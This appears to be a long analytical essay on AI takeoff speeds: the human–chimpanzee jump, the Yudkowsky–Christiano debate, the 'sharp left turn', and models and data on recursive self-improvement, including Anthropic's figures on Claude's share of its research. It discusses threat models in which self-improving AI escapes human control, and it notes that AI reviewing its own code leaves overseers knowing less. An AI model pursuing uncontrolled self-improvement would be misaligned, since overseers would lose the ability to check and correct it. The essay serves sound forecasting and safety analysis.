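In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that human culture is distinctive because it has no obvious limit on what it can contain. They accept that accumulation and faithful copying occur elsewhere in nature. Leafcutter ants, for example, hand down the fungus they farm from one colony to the next. But an ant colony passes on only a few things, such as its fungus, whereas people can pass on a recipe, a legal code or a proof. This seems a better description of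 the difference than accumulation alone, but it leaves unexplained what it is about human minds that lets them represent such a wide range of things.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024), Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault used stone tools to date the change. They counted the distinct steps needed to make tools of different ages, and compared the totals with what apes, untrained people and random flaking can achieve. Until 1.8 million years ago, making a tool took no more than about six steps, which someone could work out alone. For the next 1.2 million years it took seven at most. After about 600,000 years ago the number rose quickly, to as many as 18. Paige and Perreault infer that by then people were relying on knowledge that no individual could have reinvented in a lifetime.

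This is probably the latest date at which the cultural change could have begun, since knowledge about plants, hunting or wooden tools leaves few traces. The date also makes it hard to separate brains from culture by asking which changed first. Gingerich dates the brain's renewed growth to about 700,000 years ago, and because the dates of fossils and tools are uncertain, the two changes could have begun together or in either order.

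### Difference of degree or of kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however great, was "one of degree and not of kind." Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain fits this view well. She thinks it increasingly likely that humans have no unique cognitive abilities, only more of the abilities other animals have, in a different combination.

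Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli rejected Darwin's view in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They don't dispute that human brains evolved from ape brains, but they argue that only humans can reason about relations apart from the things that stand in them. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although a key doesn't look like a password. According to Penn and colleagues, other animals notice relations they can perceive but don't reinterpret them in terms of abstract roles.

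For example, researchers have trained pigeons and baboons to distinguish a screen of identical pictures from a screen of different ones. The animals get worse when the screen shows fewer pictures, and with only two they often do little better than chance. A person who understands "same" finds two pictures as easy as sixteen. Penn and colleagues conclude that the animals were responding to how varied the screen looked, not to whether the pictures were the same or different.

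Chimpanzees provide the hardest cases for this theory. Some chimpanzees that had learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different" could match one pair of identical objects with another identical pair, which seems to require comparing relations. Penn and colleagues reply that the animals could be matching how much variety each pair contains. They may be right, but an explanation this flexible is difficult to refute. If the tokens did help, part of the ability to reason about relations comes from having symbols for them, which humans get from their culture.

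Darwin and Penn's group also disagree less than they seem to, because a difference of degree in the brain can produce a difference of kind in what the brain can do. Whether a machine could be as far beyond humans in kind as humans are beyond chimpanzees is a separate question, and so is whether humans could understand such a machine.

### Why a threshold suits both sides

A small calculation shows how a slight improvement in brains could have had enormous effects. Suppose a group of people knows *K* techniques, passes on a share *r* of them to the next generation, and invents new ones at a rate *i* for each technique it already has. Then

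techniques in the next generation = *K* × (*r* + *i*)

If the group passes on 95 per cent of its techniques and adds 4 per cent in each generation, it loses 1 per cent per generation until only those that people easily reinvent are left. If its members are slightly better at learning and inventing, so that they pass on 96 per cent and add 5 per cent, it gains 1 per cent instead. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, it has 21,000 times as many techniques as it began with. These figures are made up, and nobody has measured either rate for early humans. But whatever the true values were, there would still be a threshold where the two rates add up to 100 per cent.

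People who credit brains for human power and people who credit culture can both accurately cite the same calculation. The first group can point out that a tiny difference between learners accounts for the whole difference in outcome, and the second that the better learners had gained only 1 per cent after a generation and would have died with much the same tools as their neighbours.

The two explanations also rest on different comparisons, one between humans and apes and the other between modern humans and their ancestors. The apes in Herrmann's study had human company from an early age and still scored half as well as toddlers on social tasks. When two species have access to much the same culture and only one absorbs it, the difference is in the brain. But a person alive today can fly to another continent with a brain no larger than that of someone who lived 30,000 years ago, and nearly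 all of that difference is cultural. So brains better explain why humans and not chimpanzees built a civilisation, while culture better explains how powerful that civilisation became.

The threshold may depend on population size as well as the brain. A comment beneath *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes isolated societies that lost complex skills such as boat-building after their populations became too small. Their brains hadn't changed, but they had fewer experts to learn from and fewer people who might improve a design. In the calculation above, a smaller population lowers both *r* and *i*. Humans might therefore have crossed the threshold, and sometimes fallen back below it, merely because their population grew or shrank.

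On any of these accounts, one better brain would not have been enough. A single modern human among chimpanzees 7 million years ago would have had no one to teach her to make a spear, and no one able to learn from her if she did. This is a problem for the claim that a gain in cognitive ability brings a comparable gain in power, at least for an individual who starts from nothing. The problem is much smaller if the individual can absorb an existing culture, as every human child does.

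Crossing the threshold to cumulative culture did not bring rapid change. If Paige and Perreault's date is right, cumulative culture was under way at least 600,000 years ago, but growth sped up greatly only with farming, about 10,000 years ago. Hanson estimates that the forager economy took 224,000 years to double, so output doubled fewer than three times in between. Small populations and an unstable ice-age climate may explain much of the delay. If so, other thresholds need not be followed by a similar one.

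## Whether machines would repeat the human jump

Human brains have roughly three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built power stations. People who expect AI to improve suddenly often draw on this comparison. They argue that a modest change to a brain once brought an enormous gain in power, so a modest improvement to an AI system might do the same, and engineers can make such improvements in months.

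The argument fails if it is only about size. Developers have several times given a new model far more than three times the computing power of the one before, and no machine has yet left the others behind as humans left the apes. It is harder to dismiss a version about thresholds, in which some small change on the way from ape to human had vast consequences and AI developers could stumble on a similar one.

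### What natural selection was not selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes and criticises much of that essay. Christiano argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at living as chimpanzees, which has little to do with inventing things, doing science or building on what others know. So simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years.

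Christiano gives two reasons why selection didn't favour such changes, even though technology has served human reproduction well. Selection has no foresight, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, while the great benefits of culture go to groups. But when an animal or its surroundings change, a skill that brought no advantage may quickly begin to bring one, and selection then starts to improve it.

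Christiano concludes that evolution changes animals gradually on the measure it selects for, but can change them very abruptly on others, such as technological ability in apes. But AI developers want useful systems from the start, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. If general ability turns out to be very useful, he expects developers to build it in as early as they can, while it is still weak, even if that makes their systems more expensive or slower. AI would then have no equivalent of the chimpanzee, which has hardly any technology despite having most of the machinery needed for it.

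Christiano calls his forecast a "slow takeoff", though it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, about five times the usual rate. He expects no jump, but he is not defending the continuity view, because he still expects a huge change of pace.

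### A small change with wide effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that natural selection did not breed chimpanzees to be useful, but thought Christiano had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that humans gained many new abilities although natural selection didn't add very many genes between chimpanzees and humans, so some small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it good at a very wide range of things. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could later cope with nuclear engineering. The addition exists whatever evolution was selecting for, so AI developers could come across it too.

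He also objected that Christiano does not distinguish between how advanced a technology is, how well the resulting system thinks, and how much it changes the world. A predecessor with 95 per cent of the technology may have far less than 10 per cent of the impact. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next round, the number of neutrons falls about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. The two reactors are almost identical, and engineers could turn one into the other in an afternoon. Cumulative culture has a similar threshold, where a group begins to gain techniques faster than it loses them.

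Yudkowsky is right that such thresholds exist and that gradual changes in design can produce abrupt changes in results. But physicists could calculate where a reactor's threshold lay, and nobody has a comparable theory of minds. The human case shows that a widely capable design is possible, but not how close today's AI systems are to one, or that developers will reach it before building many less general but still very useful systems. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, calling it "very plausibly true" that machines would first become general at a weaker level than humans did, and granting that training follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution.

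Christiano replied that if prototypes can go straight from useless to world-changing, this ought to happen now and then in ordinary industries, and he asked for examples. Yudkowsky's examples included AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. Christiano thought AlphaGo's advance equalled only a few years of progress at the earlier rate, and was possible because a large company had moved into a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He argued that an industry that has spent heavily for years has already found the easy improvements.

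Yudkowsky answered that breakthroughs often happen away from where most of the money goes. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of spending on transport, and the first atomic pile for a tiny share of spending on military research. This seems true of many inventions, but as an argument about AI it becomes weaker the more approaches companies try. It would be stronger if nearly all of them were working on one kind of system and the crucial improvement came in another.

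They also disagreed about how much the human case shows. Suppose you think there is a one in four chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that intelligence tends to arrive in leaps. You also think that if it doesn't, evolution's odd priorities, which Christiano used to explain the human leap, still had a 50 per cent chance of producing one. The human leap can then at most double your odds, to 2 to 3, or a probability of 40 per cent. If you put the chance of Christiano's explanation producing a leap at only 5 per cent, the human leap can multiply your odds by up to twenty, which raises the probability to about 87 per cent.

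Christiano pointed out this limit in his essay. Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few awkward cases often deserve little initial confidence. This is a good general warning, but Christiano's explanation wasn't far-fetched. Natural selection clearly wasn't aiming at technology, so 5 per cent seems much too low.

### What developers might overlook

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims. It gives roughly a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly a 30 per cent chance that people will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful.

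If the claim about animals is wrong, culture may have been of little use to them until their other abilities had improved. Take a technique that each learner copies correctly with probability *p*. Counting its inventor, it lasts on average

1 / (1 − *p*) generations

A technique copied with 50 per cent accuracy lasts 2 generations, at 90 per cent 10, at 95 per cent 20 and at 99 per cent 100. Better memory and closer attention raise the accuracy, *p*, a little at a time, but the technique's lifetime rises faster and faster. This counts against Christiano, because the benefit would rise steeply even for someone who had selected for culture throughout. However, developers who watched usefulness at every stage would notice the move from 10 generations to 20 before they got to 100. The lifetime rises continuously with accuracy, so how sudden the change feels depends on how fast they raise accuracy.

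People also overlook things. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized neural networks in their book *Perceptrons*, AI researchers dismissed the technique, which is now behind today's leading systems. According to the essay, someone who had never seen a species with culture probably would not have predicted how much chimpanzees stood to gain from it.

Developers may be less able to select for usefulness than Christiano assumes. They often train a system on whatever they can measure easily and hope that wider skills follow, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. GPT-3's other abilities were by-products, much as the human ability to do physics was a by-product of brains that evolved for other purposes. Christiano can reply that companies test the results and keep what works, so the industry still selects for usefulness even if a single training run doesn't. But testing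 happens after training, so it can't stop a run from producing a much more capable system than anyone planned.

More computing power can either shrink or enlarge the jump in ability that follows a late discovery. If ideas and computing power are substitutes, steady growth in computing power makes up for periods without new ideas. If they multiply each other, an idea that doubles a computer's ability adds 10 units when the hardware supplies 10 and 1,000 when it supplies 1,000, so the jump is larger if people find the idea later, when hardware is better. The essay tentatively favors the view that AI has been moving from the first situation to the second.

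The best point on Christiano's side appears in a footnote. An animal has to do everything for itself, so one missing ability can make its other talents worthless, but an AI system can work with people who fill the gaps. A program that writes well but can't check its facts is still worth money to an editor, whereas a chimpanzee with half the abilities needed for farming gets no harvest. This is a good reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow smoothly while people and machines work together, but it gives much less reason to expect the same once machines no longer need the help.

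### A channel between generations

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used the human case to forecast what he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks an AI system will at some point start to do well far outside anything it trained on, and will master fields such as physics, biotechnology and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. It needn't have practised its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Humans also abruptly overtook every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo.

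Soares's explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that has learned them can use them almost anywhere. In his account, machines would not need to improve themselves to make the jump, because humans outdid other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. The turn worries him because he expects a system's abilities, but not its good behaviour, to carry over to new situations.

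The claim is hard to test. Soares admits that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. He candidly calls this inconvenient, but it also means his confidence rests very heavily on one case from prehistory.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a special cause in culture, which let learning accumulate across generations. On his account, brains had been improving gradually all along, but before culture nearly everything an individual learned was lost when it died. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, he estimates, culture moves about 100,000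 times as fast as genetic evolution.

Pope says AI companies don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of tiny ones whose results they delete. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. So there is no billionfold waste of learning that a small improvement could end. He also disputes Yudkowsky's explanation of why humans are so versatile. Pope thinks humans acquired their range of skills by accumulating knowledge to learn from, which no small change to the brain could have supplied.

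Pope's explanation is the most specific one available, and it removes much of the reason to expect machines to repeat this jump. But his numbers are much less reliable than they look. He made up the one-in-ten-thousand share, and an adjustment to one brain isn't obviously comparable with a change in the genes of a whole species. It is also odd that farming began so long after cumulative culture did, if culture moves 100,000 times as fast as genes.

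According to *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, early humans may already have had ways of passing on knowledge and used them as much as was useful. Something else may then have made learning more valuable, so people evolved to pass on more. If that is right, the opening of a channel for passing on knowledge was a result of the change, not its cause. The cause could be something AI developers haven't yet come across, so it would be less reassuring that AI training already has such a channel.

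*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* raises a more serious objection. It argues that for human knowledge to grow, people had to pick out good ideas and build on them without limit, as well as pass them on. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero could improve by itself in a similar way because the rules of chess determine who won, and proof-checking software can provide the same kind of feedback in formal mathematics. But law, military strategy and business have no such check, so people rely on their sense of whether an idea is coherent.

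The essay judged that the AI models then available to the public could not do all this to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake during a conversation, but they didn't permanently correct what they knew the way a person or a new edition of a textbook does. The author expected that this assessment might soon be out of date. Either way, a machine that takes in human knowledge benefits from a channel that people built, and it might gain a great deal more by adding to that knowledge itself.

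A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that if someone had sent the code and computers for a modern language model back to 1950, the model might have achieved very little, because there was no internet for it to learn from. Perhaps AI has already had its equivalent of the human leap, when it absorbed in a few years what people had taken millennia to write down. Machines can't get that gain a second time. Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could still come from AI systems that do AI research or collect new data, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human leap.

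### Smooth indexes and sudden test scores

In their 2021 exchange, Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out bad and improve gradually, and that programming would get much faster well before anything dramatic happened. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's coding model Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. Christiano had some grounds to complain that someone who makes so few predictions can't claim afterwards that events have proved him right. It is also far easier for events to prove Christiano wrong than Yudkowsky, because Christiano committed himself to more specific predictions.

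Economic growth has not helped to decide between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky agreed that a year of 10 per cent growth in world output, clearly due to AI, would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own, but no such year has come. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until a machine killed everyone, because regulation would keep most useful inventions off the market. Slow growth therefore fits his view, and Christiano can still say that the faster growth is yet to come.

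The Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests of ability, gives a little more evidence. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rate has since stayed between 14 and 16 points, including the period from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The first year at the new rate brought about 7 points more than the old trend implied, or a little less than one extra year of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts counts a jump only when the extra progress is at least ten years, so by that standard the index has sped up without jumping.

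Scores on a single test can rise suddenly. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. With the standard software that the Foundation uses for every model to compare them fairly, the best score was 0.5 per cent when it released the test in March 2026, 30 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. With other software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory, the September model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. A large part of an apparent leap can therefore come from the software around a model.

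Even steady progress can produce scores like these. In a common model of testing, the share of tasks that a system solves is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If ability rises by one unit a month and every task in a test is equally difficult, the score is 0.7 per cent five months before ability matches difficulty and 62 per cent two weeks after. In an index made of many tests of varying difficulty, only a few are in this steep phase at any time. Scores on the easier tests stay near 100 per cent and those on the harder tests near zero, so the average climbs steadily while individual tests rise sharply one after another.

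The numbers in this example are invented, so their similarity to the ARC-AGI-3 scores isn't evidence that ability rose steadily. Test designers also tend to choose tasks that people can do and current machines can't, so scores on a new test start near zero and have a long way to rise. Both the effect in the example and this choice of tasks make a sudden rise on one test weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability.

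It still has some value. Coping with unfamiliar situations is close to the general ability Soares has in mind. If machines had suddenly acquired that ability, an average over many older tests could hide most of the change. Yudkowsky similarly suggested in 2021 that the decisive technology might at first make little difference on existing tasks but improve much faster on less popular ones. ARC-AGI-3 fits that description reasonably well, but so would any new test that machines quickly learned to pass.

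A smooth index has a weakness that Yudkowsky raised when he asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Nobody knows whether a point gained near the top of Epoch's scale represents as much ability as one lower down. If later points represent more ability, a straight line on the graph means progress is accelerating, and if they represent less, progress is slowing. Christiano preferred to measure how much less computing power a fixed task needs each year. This measure has a clear unit, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would track anything important.

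On the whole the record favours Christiano's picture of AI so far, since the broadest measure has risen steadily for two years. But his dispute with Yudkowsky is largely about what happens near or beyond human level, and we can learn little about that from current measurements. ARC-AGI-3 can't distinguish a system that does as well as people from one that does far better, because both would solve everything. A harder test would help only if someone could write it and check the answers. And if there is a threshold ahead, measurements taken below it may look smooth until AI reaches it. Someone who had tracked brain size in the human line over the past few million years would have seen growth slow enough to extrapolate, but nothing in the figures would have pointed to farming or steam engines.

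## Whether machines that improve machines keep speeding up progress

People have so far led the design of every AI system, so the record of steady progress can't show what would happen if machines took over that work. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow. Better machines do research faster, but each further improvement may be harder to find, and whether Good was right depends on which effect is stronger.

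### One exponent

A short equation combines the two effects:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*ʳ

Here *I* is the ability of the best machines, so the left-hand side is the speed at which ability rises. The constant *k* sets the general pace. The exponent *r* describes how strongly ability affects its own growth. If *r* is 0, ability rises at the same speed however good the machines get. If *r* is 1, machines that are twice as able improve twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If *r* is more than 1, they improve more than twice as fast.

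In this table, ability starts at 1 and *k* is 1.

| *r* | Ability at *t* = 1 | Ability at *t* = 1.9 | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | same as the last |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 29% shorter than the last |

With *r* at 1.5, ability becomes infinite at *t* = 2. Nothing real does that, so something would have to push *r* down first. But ability can grow a lot before then, since going from 4 to 400 takes less time than going from 1 to 4.

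At *t* = 0.2 the three curves are at 1.21, 1.22 and 1.23. No measure of machine ability is precise enough to tell these apart, so someone near the start of the loop can't work out *r* from a graph of past progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a more detailed model. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, which is above 1 when the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can rise above 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be very fast without the number exceeding 1, for instance because companies keep buying more computers.

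In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the design effort that goes into it by the difficulty of improving it. The philosopher David Thorstad examines what this implies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). If machines twice as able supply twice the effort, the speed of improvement is proportional to ability raised to some power *r*. When the difficulty of adding one unit of ability stays constant, *r* is 1. When the difficulty doubles each time ability doubles, *r* is 0 and growth never speeds up. Bostrom assumes that the difficulty halves each time ability doubles, which makes *r* 2 and leads to an intelligence explosion. In his example, ability doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

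*r* need not stay the same throughout. Progress may get easier while a new method still yields easy gains, then harder once researchers have made them.

### Chalmers's premise

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise that Good had left implicit. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 25 such generations, intelligence would be nearly eleven times as high.

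The premise doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, growth is exponential (*r* = 1). Growth is faster than exponential only if better machines also produce the next generation sooner.

Chalmers saw that the premise might fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case, endless generations of improvement would add only 21 per cent in total.

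He thought the gains were more likely to grow. His evidence was that Alan Turing's design ability was only a little above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in the published version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

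Thorstad is right that the example proves very little. But he argues against an extreme version of the singularity hypothesis, in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Machines might need far less intelligence than that to replace people. If self-improvement took them to three times human ability and then stopped, Thorstad's conclusion would still be correct, and people could still lose control of the future.

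### Eighteen times the research

Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, for example, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one.

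Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured the same effect for computer chips. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad reports that the industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but that doing so took eighteen times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning.

At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold while research effort grew eighteenfold, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In the growth equation, a fixed number of researchers would have produced growth with *r* at about 0.8, which means progress would have slowed, but not by much.

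That estimate presumably already includes the help that faster chips gave chip designers, as at Intel, because it compares total research effort with total progress. So the Intel loop was too weak to sustain itself. But if each doubling had made researchers a further 14 per cent more productive, the industry could have kept up its pace without adding effort.

Bloom's finding also weakens Bostrom's evidence, though less than Thorstad thinks. Bostrom wrongly assumed that it took roughly constant effort to double computers' capacity every 18 months. Thorstad concludes that improvement has been getting harder, and each doubling has indeed taken more effort. But Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed to add one unit of ability, and if ability rises in proportion to the number of transistors, that effort has fallen enormously.

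Thorstad denies that progress keeps speeding up when machines improve machines. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The games are poor evidence for his view, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead gives a player odds of about ten to one, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds of winning rise exponentially. The results for the scientific tasks are harder to dismiss.

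He also expects growth to meet physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and factories cost billions of dollars. These mainly limit how good a single chip can get, but companies can also buy more chips. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That can't last indefinitely either, since it would require a thousand times as many chips, or chips a thousand times as good, in under six years.

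### More anglers

The usual reply to Thorstad is that AI adds researchers as well as using up ideas. He anticipates this and answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who works on it. This is true, but the rate of discovery also depends on how many researchers are working. If each discovery made it possible to add another AI researcher, the rate could keep rising for a long time even as ideas became harder to find.

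The number of AI programs doing research could grow very quickly. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* claims that the mental work done by AI has been growing hundreds of times faster than that done by people. But a million copies of a program may all produce the same idea, or have to wait for the same computers to test their ideas.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether the extra researchers are enough. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs, which happens when *r* is above 1. They report that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimated in 2025, from past software and AI progress, that the accumulation of better methods doesn't meet this condition without further feedback loops.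 Cunningham and colleagues examine one such loop, in which better methods produce more capable AI, which then finds better methods.

They measure methods by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. This is close to the measure Christiano preferred. For example, matching the 2019 model GPT-2 on one standard test took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019.

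Their estimate has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, while research effort (staff and computers for experiments) has also roughly tripled. So each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of effort, much more than the 14 per cent for chips.
- A doubling of efficiency raises the score on Epoch's Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
- The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 points are enough to double research productivity, which is about 15 per cent a point.

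In a survey in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, estimates of the gain were not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, scores 16 points higher on the index. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every 8 points, or about 9 per cent a point. So the loop has recently been a bit more than half as strong as it would have to be.

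This is a useful calculation, and it avoids having to decide what a point on the index is worth, because the points cancel out. But Cunningham and colleagues admit that the numbers are very rough, and different numbers change the answer:

- They think the fourfold gain is very probably too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR, where Cunningham works, the reported gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. At 1.4 times, the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself. That falls within Naam's September 2026 estimate of 5 to 10 times, so he and Cunningham's group may disagree mainly about how much AI is helping.
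- One estimate they cite has efficiency improving tenfold a year. If so, each doubling takes only 39 per cent more effort, and a fourfold gain would already be enough.
- The 9 per cent is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came in the most recent 8 points, the loop is now above the threshold.

That last possibility matters because the effect is clearly growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them at all. An average that includes years when AI was nearly useless for research will understate its present effect. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining seems likely to be right, but nobody should be very confident of it.

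### Spurts that stall

A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. If training an AI system involves two processes and AI can reduce the resources needed for only one, progress speeds up for a while. It then stalls once the other process accounts for nearly all the resources still needed, as with the chip design that always needed 50 weeks of human thought. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a program run faster, and less where it takes many, as in testing a new architecture.

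Anthropic has already run into something similar. The Decoder reports that the company's AI now writes so much code that human review has become the new bottleneck. This bottleneck may not last, since the company could let AI do more of the reviewing, but it would then know less about what its software does.

Computing power may be harder to overcome as an obstacle. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham's group cites, estimate that better methods have raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly at large scale, a machine that found them much faster would still have to wait for larger computers. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they were looking for them, and might have found others if the supply of chips had been fixed.

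More capable AI can also bring in more revenue, which companies spend on computers to train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening inside AI companies already, and it could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop were too weak to do so alone. It is slower than the research loop, though, because it requires new factories, data centres and power stations. Local opposition can also get such projects cancelled, as happened to at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

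A loop could also speed up abilities other than the ones the tipping-point argument depends on. AI might improve quickly at mathematics, programming and the easily checked parts of its own development, but slowly at work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. The research loop would then accelerate without producing a successor, which needs to be good at far more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they add that a narrow system might discover a method that makes AI better at everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

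### Who does the work at Anthropic

Most of the direct evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. At level 0 AI plays no part. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works without human involvement.

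| | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| Claude leads (level 4), February 2026 | under 1% |
| Claude leads (level 4), August 2026 | 26% |
| Claude collaborates or leads (level 3 or above), August 2026 | over 90% |
| Claude works alone (level 5), August 2026 | none |

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

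So Claude was grading Claude. The result still has some value, especially since the same method presumably wouldn't show a rise from 1 per cent to 26 per cent without some real change. But the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely a person directs the work, which is hard to judge from written records. Independent human raters would be a much better check.

The index measures the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude does, not how much faster the work gets done, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 per cent would take as long as before. The true speed-up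 could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking what Claude did.

Figures about code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, and engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. This does not mean research is going eight times as fast, because the extra code can include experiments that lead nowhere or tools that people would once have managed without.

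Evidence about judgement bears more directly on the argument, because a machine that designs its replacement has to decide what to try. Anthropic compared its staff with Claude on choices that came up during AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. A model that makes better single decisions than people can still go wrong over a whole project. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

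OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is another hint that the tools help, since companies don't usually devote scarce computing power to tools that don't. But a share that grew a hundredfold from almost nothing may still be small.

### A loop with people in it

Whether machines are already improving machines depends partly on the definition of recursive self-improvement. As METR (2026) notes, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help.

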